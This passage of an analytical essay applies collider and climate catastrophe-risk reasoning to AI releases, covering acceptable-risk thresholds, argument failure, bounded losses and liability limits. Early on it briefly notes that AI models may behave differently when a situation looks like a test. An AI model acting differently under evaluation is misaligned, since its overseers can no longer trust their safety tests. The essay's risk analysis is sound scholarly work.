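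Advanced AI has no natural equivalent of the cosmic-ray record, and the closest substitute is the record of earlier models. If developers had released 1,000 models without a catastrophe, that record could justify another release only if K were about 1,000 or less, even if each model were a fair trial of the next. Earlier models usually aren't a fair trial, because developers build new models to do things that earlier ones could not. The most energetic cosmic rays produce collisions that exceed the LHC's, but the most capable AI model has no more capable predecessor to learn from. AI developers are closer to the position of physicists planning much more powerful colliders, for which CERN's committee said the white dwarf argument would need more work.

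Human history is another possible source of evidence. Billions of people have lived without any of them destroying the world, which is some reassurance about an AI system no more capable than a person, but much less about one that can copy itself thousands of times or outthink everybody. The arrival of human intelligence was also a disaster for many other species.

Protons behave the same way whether or not anyone is testing them, so natural collisions from billions of years ago are still good evidence today. AI testing lacks this advantage because models may behave differently when a situation looks like a test, and the people who misuse them learn new methods.

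A developer can make a better comparison for a narrower danger. If it can show that a model gives a novice no more help in making a pathogen than textbooks and search engines do, then the years people have had those without causing a catastrophe are evidence about the model too. The developer would still have to show that differences such as the model's speed and patience don't matter, as Giddings and Mangano did for the speed of black holes. The comparison fails once a model can give help that textbooks and search engines can't.

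## How small a chance of disaster was small enough for the collider?

The physicists who wrote the collider safety reports never named an acceptable chance of destroying the Earth. CERN's officials avoided the question by calling the chance zero. A few other people have proposed limits, ranging from three in a million to less than one in 10^22 a year.

### Compton's three in a million

Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, gave the oldest figure in an interview with the novelist Pearl Buck, published in a magazine in 1959. According to Buck, Compton had decided to stop the first bomb test if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was greater than three in a million, and the calculations put it slightly lower.

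A threshold of three in a million implies a K of about 330,000. If Compton counted only the people alive in 1945, about 2.3 billion, he was treating the loss of the test as no worse than the loss of 7,000 lives. That is a small number for a weapon meant to end a world war, so his limit was fairly strict if only those people count, but very lax if future generations count too.

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2000), the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent doubts that any calculation could have produced the number. Three of the project's physicists, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, had studied whether a bomb could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse and start a reaction that would spread. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, and even less likely that it would consume the whole atmosphere. They mentioned a "distant probability"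 that it might spread in some more complicated way, and wanted further work. But they gave no probability of disaster, nor any result from which someone could calculate one.

In 2000 Kent asked Hans Bethe, who had been central to the theoretical work, about the figure. Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". Bethe thought the study had settled the matter, because no bomb could plausibly create the conditions for such a reaction. Even if three in a million is a worthless estimate of the danger, it may still be the risk Compton was willing to take. Kent thinks it was, since Compton apparently never corrected the interview. People who want a numerical limit for AI still cite the figure.

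### A "comfortable margin of error"

In 1999 the Brookhaven panel used the Moon's survival to set an upper limit on the chance that its collider would make a dangerous strangelet. On the panel's most cautious assumptions, the limit was about one in 10,000 over ten years, which it said left "a comfortable margin of error". In *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, Johnson contrasts this with how US regulators treat private companies, often stepping in over a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person.

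Kent suspects that the panel misread its own calculation. If the collider were almost certain to make a dangerous strangelet, cosmic rays would have made about 10,000 of them on the Moon by now. The Moon's chance of surviving that would be e^(−10,000), effectively zero, so its survival is overwhelming evidence against near-certain disaster. But the public needed reassurance about small chances too. If the collider had a one-in-10,000 chance of making a dangerous strangelet, cosmic rays would have made only one on the Moon on average, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of escaping. Its survival is then very weak evidence of safety, with a likelihood ratio of 0.37.

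Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, who had based their case on the scarcity of exploding stars, made a similar mistake. Their main upper bound on the risk was 2 × 10^-8 over ten years, or one in 500 million a year, and they wrote that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years. At that yearly risk, the Earth would more likely than not be destroyed within that time.

After Kent's criticism, the Brookhaven panel removed the reassuring phrases and refined its calculations, which lowered the bounds about tenfold. It added that it was not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. The panel relied mainly on theoretical arguments, which Kent did not dispute. He stressed that an upper bound is not an estimate, and that the true risk may well be zero. But he thought a bound is reassuring by itself only if people would go ahead knowing that the risk was that high.

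### From 120 deaths to one in 10^22

A 2 × 10^-8 chance of killing 6 billion people amounts to 120 expected deaths. Kent argues that no government would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 members of the public. He adds that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as a certain loss of the same expected number of lives, because people are normally averse to large risks. If the chance was really as high as the 2 × 10^-8 bound, it was therefore unacceptable too. De Rújula, who led CERN's panel at the time, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population.

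On this argument, a negligible risk would have to cause much less than one expected death, which means a chance well below one in 6 billion. Kent derived a stricter limit from British guidelines on nuclear waste, which require operators to keep reducing the yearly risk to the most exposed people until it is below one in a million. He assumed that a typical accident would kill about five people. Killing everyone would be about a billion times worse, so he set the equivalent limit for that disaster at about 10^-15 a year.

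He then added future generations. If 10 billion people at a time live for 100 years each over the billion years the Earth has left, 10^17 lives are at stake. That is ten million times the number alive at any one time, so the limit falls to about 10^-22 a year.

| Figure | Chance of disaster | K at which it is the threshold | Expected deaths among 6 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compton's limit, for one bomb test | 3 × 10^-6 | 330,000 | 18,000 |
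| Bound that Dar and colleagues called safe, over ten years | 2 × 10^-8 | 50 million | 120 |
| Kent's limit of one expected death | 1.6 × 10^-10 | 6 billion | 1 |
| Kent's radiation limit, over ten years | 10^-14 | 10^14 | 0.00006 |
| Kent's limit with future lives, over ten years | 10^-21 | 10^21 | 6 × 10^-12 |

The step from five people to 6 billion is questionable. If the guidelines are meant to cap the risk to each exposed person, the limit need not get stricter as the number of people grows. A collider with a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing everyone would then comply, even though it would cause 6,000 expected deaths a year. Kent is surely right that total expected deaths should matter, but he has to rely on his argument about the 120 deaths to show this. That argument by itself supports a limit nearer to one in 6 billion than to 10^-15 a year.

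### Benefits, paralysis and asteroids

Kent considers the objection that he counts the harm from a catastrophe but ignores the benefits of the research. He replies that the comparison with 120 certain deaths already includes the benefits, because people who know what the collider is for would still reject it if it were certain to kill 120 people. He concedes that 10^-15 may be too strict, because the chance that the collider leads to a discovery that saves a great many lives could easily be greater than that, although it might also lead to a harmful discovery. But he insists that benefits can only justify a risk, not make it negligible, and the physicists had claimed that the risk was negligible.

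The concession matters because Kent's two strictest limits depend only on the size of the catastrophe, so they would be the same for a pointless experiment as for one likely to cure cancer.

Other critics told Kent that such strict limits would stop all progress. He calls this defeatism. He thinks physicists could have put much lower bounds on Brookhaven's risk by doing more theoretical work and a cautious series of early experiments. He accepts that some interesting experiments might have to wait or never happen. Governments would have to reconsider the limits if nobody could apply them consistently, but he wants to see specific examples first.

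Officials at CERN and Brookhaven had also discussed an "asteroid test". An asteroid 10 km across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years and might well wipe out humanity, so under this test an artificial risk is acceptable if it is below about one in a billion a year. Kent replies that nearly everyone now alive will die within 120 years anyway, but that this would not excuse an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year. The threshold rule leads to the same conclusion, because the asteroid is just as likely to come whether or not the collider runs, so its risk cancels out of the decision.

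### Posner's price for the Earth

Richard Posner, a US appeals judge and legal scholar, weighed the collider's benefits against its risk in his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. *The Big One*, Parson's 2007 review of the book, sets out the arithmetic. Posner valued the Brookhaven collider's benefits at $250 million a year for ten years and its cost at $1.7 billion, which left a net gain of about $400 million in present value. He valued the loss of the Earth at $600 trillion, based on 6 billion deaths, doubled to allow for future lives, at $50,000 each.

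Posner assumed a one-in-10-million chance of disaster each year, roughly midway between the bounds from the two teams of physicists. The expected loss is then $60 million a year, or about $500 million over the decade after discounting. This turns the net gain of $400 million into a net loss of $100 million, so the collider should not run.

On these figures the break-even chance is about one in 13 million a year, so Posner's assumption was only just above it. If he had used Dar and his colleagues' figure of one in 500 million, the expected loss would have been about $10 million, and the collider would have been well worth running. The answer can also change depending on whether the chance is per year or per decade. Hemel, in *The End of the World As We Know It?*, an article in Harvard's student newspaper, reports Posner's one in 10 million as the chance over the whole decade. That would give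 the collider an expected net benefit of about $350 million, but Parson's totals fit only a yearly chance.

The $50,000 is harder to defend. Economists usually value an American life at several million dollars, based on the extra pay people accept for dangerous work. Posner cut the usual value about a hundredfold for risks below one in a million, partly because people tend to ignore risks that small. Parson finds none of Posner's reasons persuasive. With a more conventional value, the loss would be 40 to 100 times larger, and the break-even chance would fall to between one in 500 million and one in 1.3 billion a year. Even the bound that Dar and his colleagues called safe would then be too high to justify running the collider.

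Parson thinks the exercise is useful because it makes people ask what the research is worth. But he thinks the numbers are so easy to change that people will mostly use them to defend a choice they have already made. Posner did not want to leave the choice to physicists, and he wanted Congress to consider creating a federal board that could forbid projects posing an undue risk to human survival.

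Physicists mostly rejected this approach. Gary Feldman of Harvard told Hemel that the risk was too close to zero for this kind of analysis to help. Kapusta (2008), in *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks*, contrasts these odds with those of a lottery. If enough people play a lottery, somebody eventually wins, but the collider might run forever without harm, because the laws of nature may not allow dangerous strangelets at all. The probability therefore measures how unsure physicists are about those laws. A decision-maker who doesn't know which laws are true still needs that probability, and has to ask how far the evidence can lower it.

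### Survivors see only survival

Part of the evidence for the collider's safety was the Earth's long survival. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out a flaw in this evidence. Suppose vacuum decay, a spreading bubble of lower-energy space, sterilised a typical region of the universe every 10,000 years. Very few planets would last long enough for intelligent life, but anyone able to study the question would live on one of them and see an unbroken record of safety. Observers see such a record whether disasters are common or rare, so on this reasoning its likelihood ratio is 1 and it provides no evidence of how common they are.

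For black holes and strangelets, Tegmark and Bostrom looked instead at objects whose destruction would have left people alive to notice it. The other planets of the solar system have survived for 4.6 billion years, and many stars are more than 10 billion years old. Astronomers have also watched distant planets pass in front of their stars, which they could not have seen if those planets had collapsed into tiny balls.

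This does not work for vacuum decay, because the bubble would travel at the speed of light and nobody could see it before it arrived. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore used the date of the Earth's formation. If such bubbles were common, few regions of space would last long, and most observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Using estimates of when habitable planets formed, they concluded with 99.9% confidence that vacuum decay reaches a given place less than once in about a billion years. They combined this with the Brookhaven report's estimate that natural collisions would trigger disasters at least 1,000 times as often as the collider would. This put the collider's risk below 10^-12 a year, which they called "reassuringly small".

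In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, Kent (2005) showed that the correction was itself flawed, because Tegmark and Bostrom had first applied the argument about the Earth's age to disasters in general. An asteroid can destroy a planet only after the planet exists. If asteroids strike at a constant rate, a planet's chance of lasting its first few billion years is the same whenever it formed, so we can't infer how common such strikes are from its formation date. Vacuum decay is different, because it would also prevent planets from forming later in the same region. In a longer version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes and rely on the Earth's age only for vacuum decay.

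Kent also objected to the factor of 1,000. Under the Brookhaven panel's most cautious assumptions, the factor was only 10, which would make the bound 10^-10 a year. He did not think even 10^-12 was reassuringly small for an event that would kill everyone and prevent all future generations.

### When the safety argument is wrong

Brookhaven had run its collider for five years before anyone noticed the gap that Tegmark and Bostrom found. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use this as one example of a general problem, argument failure. When experts calculate that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance, that is the chance if their argument is sound. The full probability has two parts:

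P(disaster) = P(sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(flawed) × P(disaster if flawed)

Suppose the argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of being seriously flawed, and the chance of disaster if it is flawed is also one in 1,000. The first part of the sum is still about one in a billion, but the second is one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the figure in the experts' report.

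The probability of disaster therefore can't be lower than the second part. If the experts refined their calculation and lowered the figure from one in a billion to one in a trillion, the total probability would hardly change. This is another evidence floor, like the one that a shared blind spot creates when a developer repeats the same test.

A one-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model of retractions in medical journals, which suggests that between one paper in 1,000 and one in 100 would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They sort flaws into mistakes of calculation, model and theory, and give examples of each. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear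 test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of lithium-7. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactivity heats it. The strangelet argument by Dar and his colleagues had about 30 steps, so a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give the whole argument a 0.3% chance of being wrong.

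Ord and colleagues imagine that society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of disaster would have to be below 1.5 × 10^-7, which corresponds to a K of about 6.5 million. They generously suppose that only one in 10,000 arguments as good as CERN's has a serious flaw. The chance of disaster, if CERN's argument is flawed, would then have to be below 0.15%. They think it too bold to assume a figure that low without a substantive argument, and conclude that CERN's safety report should not be the final word.

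That last figure is the hardest to estimate. When the security expert Bruce Schneier posted the paper's abstract on his blog, in *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events* (2009), a commenter called Randall objected that a flaw in a proof of safety is no evidence of danger. If he published a flawed proof that no pink unicorn would impale him, he would be no more likely to meet a unicorn. The formula allows for this, because if a safety argument turns out to be worthless, the probability of disaster returns to what it would have been without the argument.

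Even if CERN's safety argument is flawed, the chance of disaster from the LHC might be very low. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of three conditions: that the LHC can make black holes, that they would not evaporate, and that they would grow fast enough to matter. If the conditions are independent, the chance of disaster is one in a million. Multiplying this by a one-in-10,000 chance that CERN's argument is flawed gives 10^-10, or less than one expected death. Ord and colleagues therefore seem too quick to call any estimate below 0.15% bold. But the three 1% estimates also rely on physics that may be wrong, and if the same mistake made CERN's argument fail, this calculation fails too.

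### How independent arguments help

Ord and colleagues recommend adding separate arguments and praise Giddings and Mangano for offering three. Suppose each argument would rule out disaster if sound but has a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and disaster has a one-in-1,000 chance if all the arguments fail. One argument leaves a one-in-a-million chance of disaster. Two independent arguments leave one in a billion, three leave one in a trillion, and four are needed to reach 10^-15, the figure Kent derived from radiation policy.

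As with repeated tests, the chance of a shared mistake limits how low the chance of disaster can go. A one-in-100,000 chance of such a mistake would keep the chance of disaster from falling below 10^-8. Kent notes that the strangelet bounds, which seem to come from observation, also depend on theory, and that a mistake in the theory might undermine both kinds of evidence. Other researchers can reduce this danger by repeating the calculations independently. The physicist Francesco Calogero suggested going further, with a "blue team" to assess an experiment objectively and a "red team" to try to prove it dangerous.

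Ord and colleagues admit that *Probing the Improbable* may also contain a mistake. They suppose a 90% chance that they are wrong and the experts' figure of one in a billion should be taken at face value, and a 10% chance that the right figure is one in a million. The average is still about one in 10 million.

### Does this forbid dropping a pencil?

If any argument for safety might be flawed, this reasoning could seem to rule out every action. Another of Schneier's readers, Rob Adams, made the point with an invented "pencilet" theory, in which a pencil that hits the ground fast enough turns all matter into pencil. He assumed a one-in-10,000 chance that the physicists' arguments against pencilets are wrong and, if they are, a one-in-ten chance that pencilets are real. Dropping a pencil would then have a one-in-100,000 chance of killing 6 billion people, or 60,000 expected deaths.

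Ord and colleagues reply that nobody knows of a plausible way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so. The expected losses balance, so people can decide for ordinary reasons whether to drop the pencil.

This is right for pencils. The case for halting an activity depends on how much more likely disaster is if it goes ahead than if it stops. Anyone can invent a theory in which the universe turns into pencil unless somebody drops a pencil, and there is no reason to believe it any less than Adams's. Manson's imagined catastrophes cancelled out for the same reason.

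Without this balance, the long record of harmless pencil drops would not be enough. If people have dropped things ten billion times a day for a century, Laplace's formula still gives the next drop about a 3 × 10^-15 chance of ending the world. With 8 billion people alive, that is 0.00002 expected deaths, or about $200 of expected damage at $10 million a life. But people have also refrained from dropping things at least as often over that century, and the same formula makes refraining look dangerous too.

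The reply does not work when there is a specific danger on one side only, such as the chance that a running collider makes strangelets. Ord and colleagues offer the reply only for events with no plausible mechanism of disaster, so it was never a defence of the LHC. Randall suggested that going without the LHC could also be dangerous, because humanity might miss a discovery it later needs to survive. That is possible, but there is no reason the two chances should be equal. They would have to be extremely close to cancel out, because with 6.5 billion lives at stake, a difference of one in a billion means 6.5 expected deaths.

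Not knowing of a mechanism for disaster is also less reassuring for a new machine than for a pencil, as physicists' change of mind about black holes shows. A machine that creates conditions nobody has created before may have unknown dangers that an idle machine lacks. The LHC's defenders could answer that cosmic rays had already created similar conditions many times. Nobody could give that answer for an experiment with no natural counterpart, and it would be hard to justify assuming that the unknown dangers of going ahead were no greater than those of stopping.

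## Does a ceiling on the loss restore a workable threshold?

People proposed very different limits for the collider, partly because they disagreed about how bad it would be to lose the Earth. One way to stop the threshold from falling too far is to set a maximum loss that no outcome can exceed. Decision theorists call this a bounded loss.

If a miss can cost at most L and a false alarm costs at least F, the cost ratio K can never exceed L/F. The threshold can then never fall below

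F/(F + L)

A chance of disaster below this level does not justify halting, however terrible the disaster. The guarantee depends on F as well as L, so if withholding a safe model costs nothing, the threshold is still zero.

### The ceiling decides the answer

Suppose that withholding a safe AI model would cost the world $1 trillion, and that the worst a dangerous one could do is kill all 8 billion people. At $10 million a life, that loss comes to $80 quadrillion. K is then 80,000, and the threshold is about 1 in 80,000.

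By Adrian Kent's count, including future generations multiplies the lives at stake by ten million, which raises K to 800 billion and lowers the threshold to about 1 in 800 billion.

Other people would set the ceiling much lower. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) cites Richard Posner's $600 trillion as a minimum estimate of the cost of extinction. The table compares the three ceilings for a developer with a 1% prior. The last two columns use the earlier calculations for clean trials and for tests that share a blind spot.

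| Ceiling on the loss | K | Threshold | Clean trials needed | Highest acceptable chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $600 trillion | 600 | 1 in 600 | 6 | 1 in 6 |
| 8 billion lives at $10 million each | 80,000 | 1 in 80,000 | 800 | 1 in 800 |
| Ten million times as many lives | 800 billion | 1 in 800 billion | 8 billion | 1 in 8 billion |

A finite ceiling on the loss is not enough to make the rule usable. All three ceilings are finite, but a developer could clear a model with ordinary testing only under the lowest. Under the middle one, it would need unusually good evidence that its tests shared no flaw, and under the highest, it would in practice have to halt every time.

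Phillips-Robins favours a finite limit, but he concedes that any limit is partly arbitrary and that the result depends heavily on where it is set. He therefore wants officials who rely on such calculations to give a convincing argument in words as well.

### How an average loss can become infinite

The table assumes that every catastrophe is equally bad, but a dangerous technology could do different amounts of damage. The expected loss from a miss is the average of these amounts, weighted by their probabilities, and it can be infinite even if every possible loss is finite.

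In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that climate change might be a case of this kind. He called his result the dismal theorem. His model has two periods, the present and a future about two centuries away. He used it to work out how much consumption society should give up today to guarantee one extra unit in the future.

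The argument starts with a scale parameter, a number that controls how widely possible outcomes spread around their average. For the climate, this would be something like climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. If people knew the scale, future growth might follow a bell curve, and extreme outcomes would be very rare. But people have to estimate the scale from limited data, and the true spread may be wider than they think.

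Averaging over all the widths that the data allow produces a curve with fat tails, in which extreme outcomes are much more common than on a bell curve. On a bell curve of known width, the chance of an outcome at least six standard deviations below the average is about one in a billion. If the width is estimated from ten observations, the chance is about one in 15,000. More observations make the tails thinner, but they stay fatter than a bell curve's for any finite number of observations.

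Fat tails occur in ordinary life too. Phillips-Robins notes that the American stock market rose by 50% in its best month between 1871 and 2021. If monthly returns had followed a bell curve with the same average and spread, the best month would probably have been a gain of about 16%.

The argument also depends on how much losses matter, which economists often model with a power utility function. Under this function, an extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have less. With the parameter set to 2, a common choice, an extra unit becomes 100 times as valuable when consumption falls to a tenth of its original level, and 10,000 times as valuable when consumption falls to a hundredth. The value grows without limit as consumption approaches zero.

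Weitzman averaged these values, weighting each by its probability. The values rise exponentially as outcomes get worse, but the probabilities in a fat tail fall more slowly than exponentially. The average is therefore infinite, and society should apparently give up almost everything it has today to make the future slightly safer.

Weitzman did not take an infinite price of safety literally. He capped the loss by assuming a lowest possible level of consumption, below which people die, and set that level with a value-of-life parameter. A value of 100 means that society would give up about 1% of its consumption to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe. Studies of individuals suggest a value of roughly 100, but he thought the value for civilisation as a whole might be much higher. Under the theorem, the price of safety is finite for any finite value of this parameter, but grows without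 limit as the parameter does.

In one of his examples, the parameter is 1,000 and there is a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. Society should then pay about 83% of its consumption to avoid it. The same formula gives 33% if the parameter is 100 and 98% if it is 10,000, so the cap removes the infinity, but the answer still depends largely on which cap is chosen.

### Nordhaus's critique and Weitzman's reply

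The climate economist William Nordhaus circulated a critique in January 2009. In a later version, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he imagined that society could deflect a killer asteroid for $10 trillion. Under the power utility function, society should spend the money even if the chance of a collision were one in 10^1,000,000. He thought it more realistic to treat near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad.

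He also pointed out that fat tails make the average infinite only if they are fat enough to outweigh the particular utility function. To see how fat real tails are, he examined falls in output over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Falls of more than half were surprisingly common, at about 1% of the sample. But larger falls became rare quickly enough that he estimated the average would be infinite only if the utility parameter were at least 4. He considered that higher than people's behaviour normally implies.

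This evidence is useful for national disasters but much weaker for global ones. A country whose economy collapses can still receive trade and aid from its neighbours, but nobody outside could help after a disaster that struck everywhere. Nordhaus also used ice cores to argue that doubling carbon dioxide could not warm the planet by more than about 12°C, but a limit on warming doesn't limit how much harm each degree does.

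His objection about policy is stronger. The dismal theorem describes how bad the future might be but does not compare policies. If nothing anyone does can change the chance of the worst outcomes, those outcomes should not affect the choice between policies, just as the risk from asteroids was irrelevant to whether to run the collider.

Weitzman had answered the first version of the critique in March 2009, in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*. He agreed that it was easy to get rid of the infinity, but argued that the answer would then depend on obscure details of how one did so. He wrote that "non-robustness to subjective assumptions is an inconvenient truth to be lived with". He also argued that a policymaker who gives fat and thin tails equal odds should lean towards the policy for fat tails, because wrongly assuming thin tails would do more harm than wrongly assuming fat ones. Similarly,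 a homeowner who gets conflicting advice about fire insurance from two equally credible experts should probably buy it.

Nordhaus worried that anyone who accepted the theorem would see infinitely bad outcomes everywhere. Weitzman replied that only about half a dozen other dangers were serious candidates, including strangelets and runaway computer systems. He was less worried about asteroids, because astronomers know a good deal about their orbits and how often they have hit the Earth, and about genetically modified crops, because nature has already tried countless combinations of genes. The physicists used cosmic rays in much the same way. These examples suggest a better way to limit the loss than choosing a ceiling, which is to find evidence that the worst outcomes can't happen or are extremely rare, since such evidence thins the tail.

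In *Methodologies of Uncertainty*, Dethier argues that the economists Nordhaus and Weitzman disagreed less about evidence or mathematics than about method. Both thought the worst outcomes were very unlikely and admitted that nobody knew how unlikely. Nordhaus preferred to leave such outcomes out of the calculation until someone could estimate their probability, while Weitzman wanted to include them. If Dethier is right, better climate models alone will not settle the dispute.

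### Utility functions that stay finite

In a 2013 review of the debate, *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, the economist Antony Millner found that Weitzman's supporters could answer many of the objections by changing the model. Some critics had argued, for example, that physics limits how far temperatures can rise by any given date. Millner replied that if enough warming would reduce consumption to zero, any chance of reaching that temperature makes the result infinite again. The critics avoided this only by using formulas in which people still consume something when the average temperature reaches the boiling point of blood.

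However, the objection to the power utility function persuaded him. He proposed a function that adds a constant, ν, to a fraction of consumption before calculating its value, so that zero consumption has a low but finite value. In his example, the price of a guaranteed unit of future consumption falls by a factor of about 100 million as ν rises from 0.001 to 1, and changes little after that. He therefore suggested that values of ν above 1 might work well.

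But a ν of 1 implies a very low ceiling. In his example, this corresponds to a value-of-life parameter of about 1.6, so society would give up only about 1.6% of its consumption to remove a 1% chance of losing everything. To match the figure of 100 from studies of individuals, ν would have to be about 0.05, and even then doubling ν changes the price several-fold. The answer becomes stable only when the ceiling is lower than most people would probably accept.

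Millner also cites a theorem by Graciela Chichilnisky that, with any bounded utility function, sufficiently unlikely events do not affect the choice between two policies. He concludes that the dismal theorem is not a problem for policy choices if utility is bounded. This is correct in principle, but Chichilnisky's theorem gives much the same guarantee as the formula F/(F + L). With a high enough ceiling on the loss, an event may have to be less likely than 1 in 800 billion before it can be ignored.

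In *Economics meets statistics*, Ikefuji, Laeven and colleagues (2013) tried two other bounded functions in a simplified version of Nordhaus's climate model. They preferred one they call Pareto utility, which behaves like power utility at ordinary levels of consumption but stays finite at zero. When they replaced bell-curve shocks with fat-tailed ones, a disaster that left half the world in extreme poverty became about 43,000 times as likely, but the best policy still cut emissions by 9.1%.

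They take this stability as a sign that economists can give useful advice about catastrophes. However, the disaster still had only about a 0.002% chance of happening. In their equations, cutting emissions also does not shrink the random shocks, so it is not surprising that larger shocks barely changed the best cut.

### When individual ceilings do not limit the total

A ceiling on each person's loss may not put a useful ceiling on society's. Millner shows this with a population in which everyone has a bounded utility function but some people fear catastrophe much more than others. Suppose losing all consumption lowers a person's utility by 10^φ units, where φ measures that fear. Someone with a φ of 1 loses 10 units, and someone with a φ of 10 loses 10 billion. Each loss is finite, but if the number of people falls less than tenfold each time φ rises by 1, each rise adds more to society's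 total loss than the one before, and the total has no limit.

In a real population somebody has the highest φ, so the total is finite, but a few very fearful people could still account for nearly all of it. A government could prevent this by giving everyone's scale the same maximum. It would then be deciding how much each person's fear should count, which can't be determined from the individuals' own preferences.

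Millner also objects that Weitzman's model measures average welfare and ignores the number of people. If consumption falls almost to zero, hardly anyone will be alive to suffer from it. Millner prefers to add up how far each person's welfare exceeds a fixed level, and the shrinking population may keep that total finite. On this view, extinction is bad because of the lives people would otherwise have lived. This gives the ceiling a principled basis, but makes its level depend on how many future lives one counts.

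### What a ceiling gives up

Once a disaster reaches the ceiling, making it worse adds nothing to the loss. Suppose a government sets the ceiling at $600 trillion and values each life at $10 million. A disaster that kills 60 million people reaches the ceiling, so the government should be indifferent between that disaster and the death of everyone on Earth. It should even prefer a 50% chance of extinction to the certain death of 60 million people, because the expected loss is half as large.

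A utility function that levels off gradually avoids strict indifference, but it still gives little weight to the difference between a very large disaster and a larger one. Raising the ceiling reduces this problem but also lowers the threshold. If the ceiling is low enough to make the threshold easy to meet, some very different disasters will usually count as almost the same.

In 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger showed that any utility function without limits gives some possible gambles an infinite or undefined expected value. Ikefuji and colleagues draw the same conclusion. Someone who wants expected utility to rank every possible gamble must therefore accept a ceiling. But this argument supports a ceiling of $600 trillion and one a billion times higher equally well.

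A more substantial defence is that value may saturate. Part of what makes extinction terrible is the loss of things people share, such as science, languages and families that continue across generations. Humanity can lose these only once, and it isn't obvious that losing them would be ten times worse if humanity would otherwise have lasted ten times longer. Someone who holds this view can defend a ceiling as a claim about value, not just as a mathematical convenience.

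The defence is much less convincing for the deaths themselves. A person who dies in a disaster loses just as much whether a million others die or a billion. Saturation may therefore be a good reason not to multiply the loss by ten million for future generations, but it is a poor reason to stop counting at 60 million deaths. With the figures used here, counting all the deaths without that multiplier would leave K at around 80,000 or somewhat higher, which good evidence could meet, though with difficulty.

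### When only the company's loss has a ceiling

The law already limits what a disaster can cost the company responsible. A bankrupt company cannot pay more than it has, and under limited liability its shareholders can lose only what they invested. These limits do not reduce the harm to everyone else.

Suppose an AI company is worth $500 billion and would lose $50 billion by withholding a safe model. If it considers only its own money, a miss can cost it at most ten times as much as a false alarm, so its threshold is 1 in 11, or about 9%. For society, with 8 billion lives at stake and $1 trillion in benefits, the threshold was about 1 in 80,000. The company would release a model with a probability of danger up to about 7,000 times higher than it should accept. Its executives presumably also want to stay alive, but the threat of a lawsuit adds little to that motive because nobody could sue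 after an extinction.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, modelled accidents caused by injurers who are judgment proof, meaning they cannot pay everything they legally owe. Even if the law holds injurers liable for all the harm they cause, those with too few assets take too little care, because they will never pay the full amount. Large companies have more assets, but they can also cause larger accidents.

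Governments can require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets or to buy liability insurance. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) finds that both requirements can lead companies to make better decisions about risk. But asset requirements may also keep out small companies whose activities would be worthwhile. Insurance makes companies more careful if the insurer can see how careful they are, but can make them less careful otherwise. No insurer could pay $80 quadrillion, and an AI insurer would also have to judge whether a model was safe, which the developer could not do.

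The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed a partial solution for AI in which courts would award punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm in a way that could easily have led to a catastrophe too large for anyone to pay for. The company would then pay for the risk it took while it still had money and courts still existed to collect it.

Weil's penalties would work better for some disasters than for others. Suppose a catastrophe would kill a million people, a loss of $10 trillion at the same value per life. If smaller accidents of the same kind are 20 times as common, a penalty of $500 billion for each would cover the expected loss, and the company in the example would have just enough to pay one. At that penalty, smaller accidents would have to be 160,000 times as common as the catastrophe to cover the expected loss from the death of everyone alive. If a danger causes no smaller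 accidents first, the penalties would never apply.

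## Should very small probabilities be ignored?

A developer could treat any probability below some cut-off as zero, instead of putting a ceiling on how bad an outcome can count as being. With a cut-off of one in a million, the developer would halt only if the probability of danger was above both one in a million and the usual threshold, 1/(1 + K). The cut-off makes no difference until K reaches about a million. Beyond that, the probability needed to halt stays at one in a million, however bad the catastrophe.

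Ignoring probabilities below a cut-off would make it much easier to clear a model. At a K of a trillion and a prior of 1%, the developer would need about 10,100 clean trials instead of about 10 billion.

### From Bernoulli to de minimis rules

In a 1714 letter, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested ignoring very small probabilities to solve a puzzle he had invented, the St Petersburg game. In the game, someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if that takes one flip, $4 if two, $8 if three, and so on. Each possible prize adds $1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite, although half of all players win only $2.

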